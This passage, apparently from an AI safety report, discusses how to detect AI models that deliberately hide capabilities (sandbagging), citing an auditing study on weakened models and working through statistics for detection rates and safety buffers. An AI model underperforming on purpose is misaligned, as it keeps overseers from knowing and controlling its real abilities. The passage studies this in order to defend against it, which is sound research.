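Tests on deliberately weakened models come closer to measuring that kind of failure, because the developer knows what each model could do before the change. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate detection rates, and cautions that artificially restricted abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Even a perfect record on ten independent models would show only that the detection rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence.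 *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates.

Developers could also compare their estimates for older models with what people later found those models could do. If the sensitivity is constant, the average shortfall is one divided by the sensitivity. An average shortfall of half a unit across ten models would give an estimated sensitivity of 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.4 if the shortfalls were independent. The safety buffer needed for a 90% chance of detection would then be between 0.7 and 2.4 units, and a cautious developer would use the larger figure. Even that could be too small, because people may still not have found everything the old models could do, and tests of harder capabilities may be less sensitive.
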